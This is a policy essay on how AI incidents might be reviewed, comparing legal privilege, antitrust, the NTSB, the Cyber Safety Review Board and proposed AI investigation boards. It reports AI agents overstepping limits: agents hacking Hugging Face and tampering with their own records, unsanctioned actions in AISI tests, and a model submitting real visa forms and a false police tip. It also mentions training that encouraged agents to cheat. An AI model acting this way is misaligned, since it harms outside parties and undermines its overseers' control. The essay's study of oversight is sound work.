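Companies can already get some legal protection by having their lawyers commission an investigation. They can then claim that the report is privileged because it contains legal advice or was prepared for expected litigation. CrowdStrike's work for OpenAI's outside lawyers may be privileged on these grounds.

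American courts consider a report's actual purpose when deciding whether a company can withhold it. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to give customers' lawyers a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. In 2015 a federal court in Minnesota let the retailer Target withhold most of the work that one team did for Target's lawyers, which the company had kept separate from another team's ordinary investigation.

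This gives companies a reason to run two investigations, one to learn what happened and another, protected by legal privilege, to prepare a defence. Lawyers may then want the more candid analysis kept in the privileged investigation, where engineers and outside reviewers will never see it. Wei and Heim cite research that firms worried about lawsuits may also keep less documentation, which would leave any later review with fewer records.

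Privilege is especially hard to reconcile with shared review. Most federal appeals courts hold that a company that voluntarily gives a privileged document to the government can no longer withhold it from private plaintiffs. A developer's lawyers could therefore sensibly advise against showing a government evaluator the company's best analysis. Legislatures can fix this by providing that sharing a document in a review does not waive privilege, as the 2022 cyber-reporting act does for the reports it covers. This may be the easiest of the protections to justify, because the company would otherwise have kept the document to itself, so victims lose nothing.

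### Antitrust law and sharing between competitors

If a review finds a flaw that other developers probably share, those developers should hear about it. But competitors that exchange detailed information about their products may worry about antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain competition. In 2023, Anthropic raised the question of how this law applies to safety information.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about cyber threats and defences for security purposes without breaching federal antitrust law. The exemption does not cover price-fixing or dividing up a market. It would probably cover the technical signs of an attack by AI agents, but perhaps not an explanation of how a training method made such an attack more likely. Congress let the act lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025, so companies cannot treat the protection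 as permanent.

The legal risk depends on what the companies do with the information. Sharing a warning that a certain kind of training had encouraged agents to cheat seems fairly safe. An agreement by the leading developers to stop using that training, or to delay their next models until they have a remedy, looks much more like a restraint on competition. A government body could reduce the risk by receiving each company's findings separately and sending every company the same warning, without revealing release plans or commercial details.

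### Does protection shield negligence?

The main objection to these legal protections is that they shield companies at the expense of the people harmed. If the July attack had exposed a small company's customer records, that company would have needed to prove what OpenAI knew and when. OpenAI had the relevant evidence, so a rule that kept its internal analysis out of court could have left the victim unable to prove a justified claim. Wei and Heim describe earlier cases in which manufacturers obtained broad court orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public.

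Exposure to enforcement can also improve safety. In one study, laws that required companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because companies became more careful. A state that gave up enforcement in exchange for more candid reports might lose some of that effect.

Defenders of protection reply that it should cover the review's analysis but not the facts. American law already makes this distinction in several places. The Supreme Court held in 1981 that attorney-client privilege protects what a client tells a lawyer but not the underlying facts, and the NTSB rule and the 2022 cyber-reporting act work similarly. Under such a rule, a victim could still obtain transcripts, security alerts and records of who approved a test, and could question the staff under oath. The victim could not use the reviewers' opinion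 that the approval was a mistake.

That answers most of the objection, but AI makes it harder to separate facts from analysis. Suppose reviewers rerun a model 300 times and find that it attacks a real target in 40% of runs. The company might call this figure analysis because it would not exist without the review, but a victim without access to the model could not produce it independently. A fair rule would treat test results as facts and protect only the reviewers' interpretation, recommendations and discussions. It would also require the company to preserve the model and its records until the victims have had time to sue.

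The facts may be disputed. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. In OpenAI's published account, its staff followed up an internal alert, linked it to the attack and contacted Hugging Face. A shared review with access to both companies' messages could probably resolve this discrepancy quickly, which would help victims too.

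### Duties that pull in different directions

Even a company that wants to cooperate fully has other legal duties, many of which predate frontier AI.

| Duty | What it may require | Conflict with a shared review |
|---|---|---|
| Securities law | A company listed in the US must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material | Investors may have to hear of the incident before reviewers understand it |
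| Data-breach law | EU rules generally give a company 72 hours to notify a regulator of a personal-data breach; US states require notice to affected residents and often to the attorney general | A confidential review cannot keep the breach from enforcement authorities |
| Contract | Customers, test contractors and cloud providers may have a right to confidentiality; insurers often forbid a company to admit liability without their consent | The company may need permission to share transcripts or to agree to a finding of fault |
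| National security | Officials may classify information about a threat or a weakness | The company may be unable to warn victims, investors or other developers |

The same event can trigger several of these at once. The securities rule concerns a company's own systems, so it might not apply when agents attack an outsider, but it could apply if they also compromised the developer's infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents did. A listed developer in that position would have to decide within days what to tell investors, whereas a thorough review can take months.

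Confidentiality in a review can't override a duty to disclose, so the parties should identify any such duties when they agree the terms. They also need to watch for inconsistent accounts. If a company tells investors that it has contained an incident but tells an evaluator that it isn't sure, a plaintiff may later present the difference as deception. The company could base every notice on the same dated chronology of established facts, which would also note what remains uncertain. The analysis could follow under whatever legal protection applies.

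If the government asks a company to keep secret an incident it would otherwise have to disclose, the company cannot resolve the conflict alone. The US securities rule lets the attorney general delay disclosure if disclosing would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Most private contracts and review agreements have no equivalent provision, so the parties would have to add one.

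### What officials stand to gain or lose

Government bodies also have incentives that can make them worse partners than their public mandate suggests. A government evaluator that tests models by agreement needs the developer to invite it back, just as METR does. If it criticises one company harshly, that company and others may give it less access. An agreement that guarantees access for several years, or a law that requires it, would reduce the pressure to soften criticism.

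Politicians, by contrast, are tempted to act visibly. A subpoena or lawsuit shows voters that an official has acted, while a careful joint review may produce nothing visible for months. Republicans and Democrats both pursued OpenAI in 2026 and had good questions to ask, so their inquiries were not necessarily insincere. But a developer has reason to expect that officials will use an embarrassing finding publicly, especially before an election.

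Political pressure can also work in a company's favour. President Trump called warnings about AI's dangers a "HOAX" in September, ABC News reported, and he has resisted calls to slow its development. A federal body that reports to him might hesitate to conclude that a leading American developer had been reckless, or that the whole industry shared a serious flaw. This is one reason the US evaluator's independence matters.

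Secrecy also tends to make cooperation one-sided. Officials who hold classified information or other developers' confidential findings may accept a company's evidence and share nothing in return. They may have good reasons, but the company then gets little from the review, and S stays low. Even a short unclassified statement confirming that another developer has seen the same failure, and naming the type of safeguard that stopped it, would give the company information it could not have obtained alone.

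## Independent investigation boards

A developer has less to fear from an investigator that cannot fine or sue it. The United States has had such an investigator for transport for decades, and after the attacks of 2026 members of Congress proposed similar bodies for AI. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a similar body for cybersecurity, completed three reviews between 2022 and 2024, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

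### How the NTSB investigates an accident

The National Transportation Safety Board began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation. In 1974 Congress made it independent of the department and authorised it to evaluate how well government agencies protect transport safety. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. According to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the board cannot regulate or start enforcement action. It must investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States and selected accidents in other kinds of transport.

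After a major crash, the NTSB launches a team of specialists led by an investigator-in-charge. The agency takes on more than 1,300 new domestic accidents and incidents a year, but its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists only 242 domestic launches.

The investigator-in-charge then names the parties, which are organisations whose staff, work or products played a part in the accident and that can supply technical experts. After an airliner crash these typically include the airline, the manufacturers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union. The FAA takes part by law. A party can't send lawyers or insurers, nor can people with claims arising from the accident take part. Each party's representatives sign a statement that they will follow the NTSB's direction and are not there to prepare for litigation.

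Party experts join NTSB investigators in groups that each cover one subject, such as engines, maintenance or human performance. They help examine the wreckage, explain how the equipment works, and sit in on interviews. An NTSB employee leads each group and writes a factual report, which the party experts check for errors. The NTSB can also issue subpoenas and hold hearings. Its hearing on the January 2025 midair collision near Washington lasted 33 hours over three days. The factual reports go into a public docket, so outsiders can read much of the evidence before the board reaches a conclusion.

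NTSB staff then write the analysis without the companies, and only the board's five members vote on the findings and the probable cause. A party may submit its own written theory of the accident but does not take part in the deliberations. The probable cause is not a finding of legal liability, and litigants cannot use the board's report in a suit for damages.

Finally, the NTSB issues nonbinding recommendations. By September 2025 it had issued 15,682 to more than 2,500 recipients. The secretary of transportation must reply within 90 days, and the NTSB asks other recipients to do the same. NTSB staff assess each reply and keep the recommendation open until the recipient has acted, found an acceptable alternative or refused. They then close it as acceptable or unacceptable. The NTSB's annual report includes the recommendations that the Department of Transportation and the Coast Guard failed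 to satisfy, accidents that the NTSB should have investigated but did not, and investigations that have taken longer than 12 months.

This tracking would be fairly easy to copy for AI. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI described its own fixes, and nobody had a continuing duty to check them. A public list of promised changes, each marked as done or not done, would make it harder for a company to let one lapse once press coverage ended, though someone would still have to test the fixes.

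### How well the party system works

The reasons for letting companies take part in investigations are mostly practical. A board with about 400 employees cannot employ an expert on every aircraft, ship and pipeline, and the people who designed a part usually know best how it might fail. Companies can also start on a remedy as soon as they see the evidence.

Companies that join an NTSB investigation as parties may also be future defendants. Their engineers learn things in the investigation that are useful to the companies' lawyers, even though the lawyers have to stay outside, and bereaved families have no such advantage. In 1999 the research organisation RAND, which the NTSB had asked to examine its methods, concluded that the party system was potentially unreliable in some complex accidents because party representatives might be serving interests other than safety. RAND recommended that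 the NTSB draw more on independent experts, such as those in universities and government laboratories.

The crash of USAir Flight 427 near Pittsburgh in 1994, which killed 132 people, shows both the conflict of interest and the main protection against it. Boeing and the pilots' union were both parties to the investigation. Boeing argued that the pilots' actions could explain the crash, while the union blamed the rudder of Boeing's aircraft. Boeing contributed a great deal of engineering evidence, but the union had its own experts and an interest in challenging Boeing's theory, and neither party had a vote. After four and a half years, the board concluded that the rudder had probably jammed and moved in the opposite direction to the pilots' command.

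The NTSB had more difficulty getting evidence when it investigated Alaska Airlines Flight 1282. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 in flight, and the NTSB found that four bolts meant to secure it had been missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. Two months into the investigation, NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy told senators that Boeing had not supplied the names of the workers who handled such panels at its factory. Boeing supplied them after the hearing. It could not produce a record of the work on the panel, and it had recorded over its security video under a 30-day retention policy. Even an agency with subpoena power and long experience of a company can therefore be too late to obtain evidence. The NTSB blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight at Boeing and also criticised the FAA, which was itself a party to the investigation.

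The NTSB disciplines parties to its investigations mainly by excluding them. In 2018 it removed Tesla from an investigation of a fatal crash after the company published information about the case. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information because Boeing had briefed reporters about the Alaska Airlines inquiry, and it said it would subpoena the company to appear at a hearing. An excluded company loses its early view of the evidence and its chance to question witnesses. Exclusion works because the NTSB can still compel the company to hand over the information it needs. If a board without subpoena power expelled an AI developer, the board would lose its best source of information, and the developer might welcome the expulsion.

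### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up the following year. Its purpose came from the NTSB, but its structure was different. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* described it at its launch as a public-private partnership of up to 20 experts. The members were officials from security agencies and executives from technology and security companies, and all of them had other jobs. The deputy chair was a Google executive. Companies that would have been parties to an NTSB investigation were therefore helping to write the board's conclusions.

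The board also lacked subpoena power, and it depended on DHS for its cases and its support staff. It completed three reviews:

- **Log4j (2022).** The board examined a serious flaw in a free software component that a vast number of products contained.
- **Lapsus$ (2023).** It studied a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who had broken into large companies with fairly simple methods.
- **Microsoft (2024).** It investigated how hackers linked to China had read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary.

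Biden's order told the Cyber Safety Review Board to start with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies reached federal agencies through a software company's updates. The board reviewed the Log4j vulnerability instead and never reviewed SolarWinds. Log4j was worth reviewing, but it did not threaten to embarrass any large company or federal agency in the same way. The NTSB is less able to avoid awkward cases because the law requires it to investigate every civil aviation accident.

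The Microsoft report is the best evidence that such a board can be tough on a powerful company. It called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The board also got the public record corrected. In September 2023 Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers probably obtained a key that let them into customers' accounts. The explanation was inaccurate, as Microsoft admitted to the board in November, and a reviewer that relied on it would have got the cause wrong. Microsoft did not correct the published version until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

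In May 2024 Microsoft said that it would tie part of its senior executives' pay to security. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress the next month that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the report had raised. The report was probably not the only reason, because Microsoft had started a security programme before it came out, and Russian hackers had broken into its executives' email in the meantime. The board never established how the hackers it was investigating had got the key, and it did not last long enough to follow up its recommendations as the NTSB does.

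Microsoft cooperated without a subpoena, but it sells a great deal of software to the federal government and had much to lose by refusing. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, witnesses disagreed about whether the board could keep relying on voluntary cooperation (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024). John Miller, representing a technology trade association, opposed giving it subpoena power. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said a subpoena would be useful when a company had profits to protect, according to The Washington Times (2024). In the newspaper's view, conflicts of interest would also be difficult to eliminate, because cybersecurity experts move between government and industry and the leading firms have government clients.

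In written testimony, Herr (2024) asked senators not to treat the first version of the cyber board as final. The first American body to investigate air accidents dates from the 1920s, and the NTSB took its present form only in the 1970s, after long fights over its membership, size and independence. The cyber board had less time before the Trump administration dismissed its members, midway through an investigation of Chinese hacking. Hanson (2026) reported in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that the board was still empty in November 2026. Four Democratic senators had asked DHS to restore it, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*.

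The board's members were easy to remove because the board existed by executive order. DHS had seen this weakness earlier, and its draft law, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), would have put the board in statute while keeping it inside the department. The Hill's *Torres pushes for cyber security reform after Crowdstrike meltdown* reported that Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, announced a bill in 2024 with the same aim, so that no later administration could abolish the board. Congress did not pass either bill.

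### Proposals for an AI board

The idea of an NTSB for software is older than today's AI models. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, which would review major systems before their release, monitor them in use and investigate their failures. This role would be broader than the NTSB's and would create a conflict of interest, because the board might have to investigate the failure of a system it had approved.

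The Hugging Face attack revived interest in the investigative part. On 30 July 2026, a coalition of AI policy and safety groups sent a letter asking the Trump administration to open an independent investigation, MeriTalk reported. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI led the letter, and the signatories included the Future of Life Institute and Public Citizen. They wanted the government to work with independent auditors to find out how the breach happened and whether existing safeguards and reporting rules were adequate. They asked for a single inquiry, which the administration could have started without a new law, but it would have needed OpenAI's cooperation or some other agency's legal powers.

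Two bills would create permanent boards. Representative Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced a rival bill, the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, in September.

| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | ROOT CAUSE Act | Markey's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Independent agency | Inside DHS | Inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS | Independent, coordinating with the commerce secretary |
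| Members | Five, full-time, confirmed by the Senate | Up to 20, part-time, from government and industry | Rules on membership and conflicts of interest | Five, confirmed by the Senate, at most three from one party |
| Subpoena power | Yes | No | None mentioned in press accounts | Yes |
| Choice of cases | Law requires many | DHS | Majority vote under published criteria | Major cyber incidents, near misses and systemic weaknesses |
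| Status in December 2026 | Working | Vacant since January 2025 | Introduced | Introduced |

The ROOT CAUSE Act would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board to find the root causes of significant cyber incidents and recommend ways to prevent more of them. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the board would have no regulatory or enforcement authority and that its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. It also reported that the bill has rules on access to information and the protection of sensitive material. Neither its account nor ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* mentions a power to compel evidence. The rules on access could include such a power, or they could cover only what companies choose to hand over, which would leave the new board with the old one's main weakness.

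Its scope is narrower than its name suggests. According to ExecutiveGov, it would cover major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The Hugging Face attack would probably qualify, but a model that deceived its developer in a test without breaking into anything probably would not, nor would a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice. Depending on how the bill defines "major", it could also set a harm threshold like the one that kept the July attack out of California's law.

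The board's position inside CISA is also a problem. CISA helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure, so in a serious review the board might have to examine whether CISA itself had missed a warning. The NTSB, by contrast, could criticise the FAA over the Alaska Airlines accident without reporting to the same secretary as the FAA. But CISA already has cyber specialists and relationships with companies, and a board that uses them could start work sooner and at less cost. The majority vote could keep the board from chasing trivial cases, but it could also let members with ties to the industry block an important one.

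The board proposed in Markey's bill is closer to the NTSB. Johnson (2026) reported in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that it would have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts, and would work separately from enforcement and without assigning legal fault. Markey objects that companies now control what the public learns about their failures and have little incentive to disclose them. Outside investigators can't fully solve this, as METR's restricted terms at OpenAI showed. The bill would also create a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses and require the board to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*.

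Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and they would then have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) noted in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Democratic control probably helps Markey's version, and the other bill has a Democratic sponsor in Torres. But Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that Democrats at a House hearing on 2 December mostly promised investigations of AI companies and new rules for them. Members who want to question executives in public may be reluctant to give the best cases to a board that does not assign blame.

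A statute would not fully protect a board, because an administration that could not abolish it could still leave its seats empty or deny it staff. In 2025 President Trump removed Alvin Brown, a Democratic member of the NTSB, although the law allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Brown sued. The NTSB kept working because it had other members and a permanent staff. A new board with five members and few employees would be much easier to paralyse.

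### Does the comparison with air crashes hold?

Aircraft carry standard recorders that survive a crash, but AI agents have no equivalent. Developers decide what to log and how long to keep it, and agents in the July attack tampered with their own records. This is a serious difference, but regulators could narrow it. Aircraft have recorders because governments required them, though the requirements still fall short of what investigators need. The cockpit recorder on Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 kept only two hours of sound, and the audio of the accident was overwritten before anyone saved it. A bipartisan bill would require AI companies to preserve forensic records, including model weights and telemetry, after certain incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. Investigators could then rerun the failed system hundreds of times from just before the accident, which the NTSB can't do with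 an aircraft.

A better objection is that investigations are slow. The Alaska Airlines investigation took about 17 months, and in that time an AI developer might have replaced the model in question several times. Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, made a similar complaint about regulation at the December hearing. He thought Congress would take two or three years to produce it, and that the technology would be different by then. But a board can act before it finishes investigating. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March 2025, less than two months after the collision near Washington, and finished the full investigation in early 2026. An AI board could likewise publish the basic facts and any urgent warning within weeks.

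Some findings also remain useful after the model is retired. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told the same hearing that the Hugging Face incident and others like it traced back to human decisions about test environments, credentials and supervision. He was arguing for using existing law, but his point also supports an investigation board. OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July would still be worth studying even if the company never used that model again. Findings about how a particular training run encouraged an agent to cheat may go out of date much sooner.

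Publication is harder. The NTSB's public docket lets outsiders check its reasoning, but a full docket on an AI attack could contain working intrusion methods, and perhaps enough about a training process to help a competitor. Existing boards already withhold some evidence. The NTSB publishes transcripts of cockpit recordings but not the audio, and the Cyber Safety Review Board was exempt from some transparency rules because its members handled sensitive material. An AI board could publish its findings and give a fuller version to people with clearance. The public would have to take more on trust than it does after a plane crash, but it would be trusting a body that had read everything and did not work for the company.

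A board would also need someone to challenge the developer's account. The party system depends partly on rivalry, as when the pilots' union disputed Boeing's account of the rudder. In many AI incidents, one company designed the model, trained it, ran the test and kept the logs, and no union represents the people who saw the alerts. A board could name as parties the victim, the contractor that built the test and the supplier whose software the agents exploited. In the July case, this would have brought in Hugging Face and JFrog, which both had their own records. None of these parties would know much about the model's training, so the board would need its own experts or experts from another developer, who might learn a competitor's secrets.

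Independent experts are scarce and expensive. The NTSB asked Congress for $145 million to fund 445 full-time positions in 2027, or about $326,000 each. At that rate, a board with 40 staff would cost about $13 million a year, not counting computing or the extra pay needed to compete with frontier developers' much higher salaries. Money alone won't remove conflicts of interest, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. The NTSB, which employs former airline staff, manages similar conflicts through disclosure and recusal. A small permanent staff that borrowed specialists for each case but excluded them from the final analysis would be less compromised than a board that included industry executives.

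The NTSB has influence partly because the FAA can turn a recommendation into a rule that every airline must follow. No American agency has comparable power over frontier AI. If an AI board had recommended after the July attack that developers isolate hacking tests more strictly, each company could have decided for itself whether to comply. Publicly tracking their responses would put some pressure on companies that refused, and customers or insurers might add more, but the board's recommendations would have much less influence than the NTSB's until a regulator could make them binding.

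AI incidents also cross borders more easily than aircraft do. In September OpenAI confirmed that in June its agents had breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, a government agency. The Australian prime minister said the company notified his government on 10 September, in a message to a general inbox. Under international aviation rules, the country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, and the country that designed or built the aircraft can send a representative with access to the evidence. The NTSB supports more than 450 new foreign investigations a year in this way. Markey's bill focuses on federal systems and critical infrastructure, so it might not have given its proposed board clear authority over the Australian case. No treaty gives Australian investigators a right to see OpenAI's records.

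## Joint review with government evaluators

Congress has not created an investigation board for AI, but several developers already let government evaluators test their models. These evaluators include the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart within NIST, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, when the Trump administration renamed it after adopting the term "super intelligence" for AI. Both bodies work with developers mostly by consent, so their role after an incident depends on what the developers will agree to.

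### Repairing a flaw together

In July 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that could browse websites and use software for a customer. CAISI's testers found two security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to take over the agent's session and impersonate the customer on other websites. CAISI reported the flaws and analysed them with OpenAI, which fixed them within one business day, according to an account OpenAI published that September.

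Repairing a flaw like this is much easier than reviewing a failure. CAISI could demonstrate the attack at any time, and both sides could confirm the repair by checking that the attack no longer worked. As far as anyone has reported, no attacker had used the flaws, so OpenAI had no victims to compensate and little to fear from discussing them. After an incident, the records may be incomplete, the people who know most may expect a lawsuit, and no single test can confirm that an explanation is right. A repair can also succeed without anyone asking why the company's own testers missed the flaw, which a review would probably ask first.

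The voluntary agreements reflect this difference. When NIST announced the first, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, it said the centre would get access to major new models before and after their release and would work with the companies on ways to evaluate and reduce risks. It did not mention investigating incidents. A developer can still invite an evaluator in after something goes wrong, and an evaluator with access to a released model can rerun some of what happened. But access to released models would have helped little with the Hugging Face attack, because an unreleased research model carried out most of it.

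The 2026 arrangements also focused on the period before release. In early June, President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework for early government access to frontier models, as Representative Andy Ogles explained at a hearing (Hendrix, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, suggested that companies let the government examine their most dangerous models for 30 days to look for weaknesses in power grids and hospitals. He said the companies had agreed that this was a good idea (Military Times, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, 2026).

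Later that month the government responded very differently to another reported flaw. Anthropic had tested its model Fable 5 with the government and received approval to release it, a person close to the company told the Miami Herald. Amazon researchers then found a possible way around the model's safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable and a related model, Mythos, and Anthropic suspended both for all users. The company had 90 minutes to comply and received no detailed explanation beforehand, according to a person close to it cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Officials had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, an administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

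Officials may have had good reasons to act fast. But a developer that finds a serious flaw can no longer assume that reporting it to the government will lead to a quiet repair. The government may instead order the product off the market, and companies don't seem able to tell from the voluntary agreements which to expect.

### When the evaluator's own test goes wrong

In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions during its tests. It counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). If the actions had been scattered at random, they would have fallen in about 18 different runs. The clustering suggests that some runs had conditions that encouraged such behaviour, or that an agent that had overstepped once was more likely to do it again. The numbers are too small to be sure, but reviewers could check both explanations against the transcripts.

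Neither the evaluator nor the developer would be a neutral reviewer of an incident in the evaluator's own tests. The evaluator writes the task, chooses the agent's tools, sets up the network and watches the monitors. A mistake in any of these can contribute to an incident, as happened when an outside partner's tests left Anthropic's models connected to the internet. If AISI led the review, it would be judging its own staff. The developer would benefit from a finding that the test was at fault.

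AISI deserves credit for publishing the figures, because it had a reason not to. It relies on voluntary access, and a company may hesitate to send its most capable unreleased model to a laboratory that has trouble containing agents. But publishing an account of its own mistakes is not the same as having someone else examine them.

A reasonable solution would be to treat the evaluator as the NTSB treats the FAA. An evaluator whose test went wrong would hand over its records and answer questions, and another body would write the conclusions. That body could be CAISI for a British test, AISI for an American one, or a third-party evaluator such as METR. The testing agreement should name this body in advance and specify whether the evaluator or the developer notifies any victims. California's SB 53 requires the developer to report incidents, but the developer might not know about one in a government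 laboratory until the evaluator tells it.

### The visa forms and the Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted real applications for American visas. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. The department counted 20 applications, one in May and 19 in August. It processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

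Anthropic found most of these cases itself by extending the search of test transcripts it had begun in July, and it told the State Department on 8 October. Its public report did not name the agency that received the practice-form submission, and the department released the number of visa applications separately, as PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) noted. Readers therefore had to combine the two accounts.

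The Super Intelligence Force responded the next day. Trump had announced this task force on 4 October with four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair; Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office; and Michael, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The leaders said companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". They also expected full cooperation with federal and state law enforcement but named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*.

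According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Clayton later said that officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. These demands are sensible, but they concern response and repair. Neither Clayton's remarks nor the Force's statement, as the press reported them, called for a joint examination of why the model had responded to a broken practice form by looking for the real one.

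The visa case would have suited shared review well because it was fairly small, nobody was hurt, and both sides had evidence. Anthropic had the transcripts and the model. The State Department presumably had server records, which it could have searched for similar incomplete applications from other sources. Finding some could have meant that other developers' agents were making the same mistake, which Anthropic could not have discovered alone.

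A demand for immediate disclosure also does not speed up detection. In another test, on 18 July, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The Force's demand could have shortened only the nine-day delay in reporting.

### What Michael has to build

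The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force put Michael in charge of building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, but two days later Clayton said the Force was considering mandatory reporting.

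An early-warning system could lead to reviews if somebody were responsible for following up the warnings. But the system's leadership gives developers reasons to be careful. Ferguson's FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic its legal demands the day before the Force met. Michael's department is disputing the military use of Anthropic's models with the company, which has sued the administration over being labelled a supply-chain risk. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to organise its criminal and civil cases involving AI, and that task force is also its main contact with the Force, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

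Senior leadership also has advantages. A company might be able to report once instead of separately to several agencies, and Clayton can draw on intelligence that an ordinary evaluator never sees. But developers probably won't be candid unless Michael puts in writing which officials may read a report and how they may use it.

### The October practices

The day after the Force's meeting, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which describes ten practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation. All ten are voluntary, so they do not require any review.

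The definition of a "control incident" is broad. It covers any incident in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the controls that keep it under human oversight. Unlike most of SB 53, the definition doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. The visa forms seem to qualify, depending on how one reads "significant". The agencies also define near misses, as events that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

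*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at NIST's May workshop, distinguishes attacks on AI systems from incidents in which a system causes harm through misuse or malfunction. Responders have decades of cybersecurity guidance for attacks, but much less for misuse and malfunction.

Several of the practices deal directly with review. The table compares the main ones, as summarised in The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, with what happened after the Hugging Face attack.

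| What the agencies recommend | What happened in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Preserve model weights, checkpoints, environments and logs as far as the investigation needs them | OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model, and outside investigators could not query it |
| Have humans verify key facts, and cross-check with models from a different family | METR's team relied on an OpenAI model that was also one of the two attackers |
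| Verify containment before restarting agents | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken control of an internal system |
| Check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it | OpenAI says its new monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach |
| Share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders | Hugging Face's chief executive was still asking OpenAI in public for details on 25 July |
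| After any mandatory reports, voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA what the agents did and why | OpenAI's report lists no government body among the participants |

The agencies also call for root-cause analysis and an after-action report, and they advise companies to consider an independent forensic audit. A developer that followed all of this would review incidents much better than most have so far. It would still be the developer's own review, because the government's role is to receive information and none of the ten headings covers joint analysis of an incident.

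The after-action report may not reach the government in a useful form either. The practices don't address legal privilege, and The National Law Review advises companies to consider having lawyers direct the investigation. A company that follows this advice has a reason to send CAISSI only a short summary.

The definition could also be hard to apply because it excludes actions caused by an outsider, for example through malicious text that the agent reads on a website. A developer often won't know whether that happened until it has investigated, so it may have to finish a review before it can classify the event as a control incident. That is a good reason to involve the NSA before the developer settles on an explanation.

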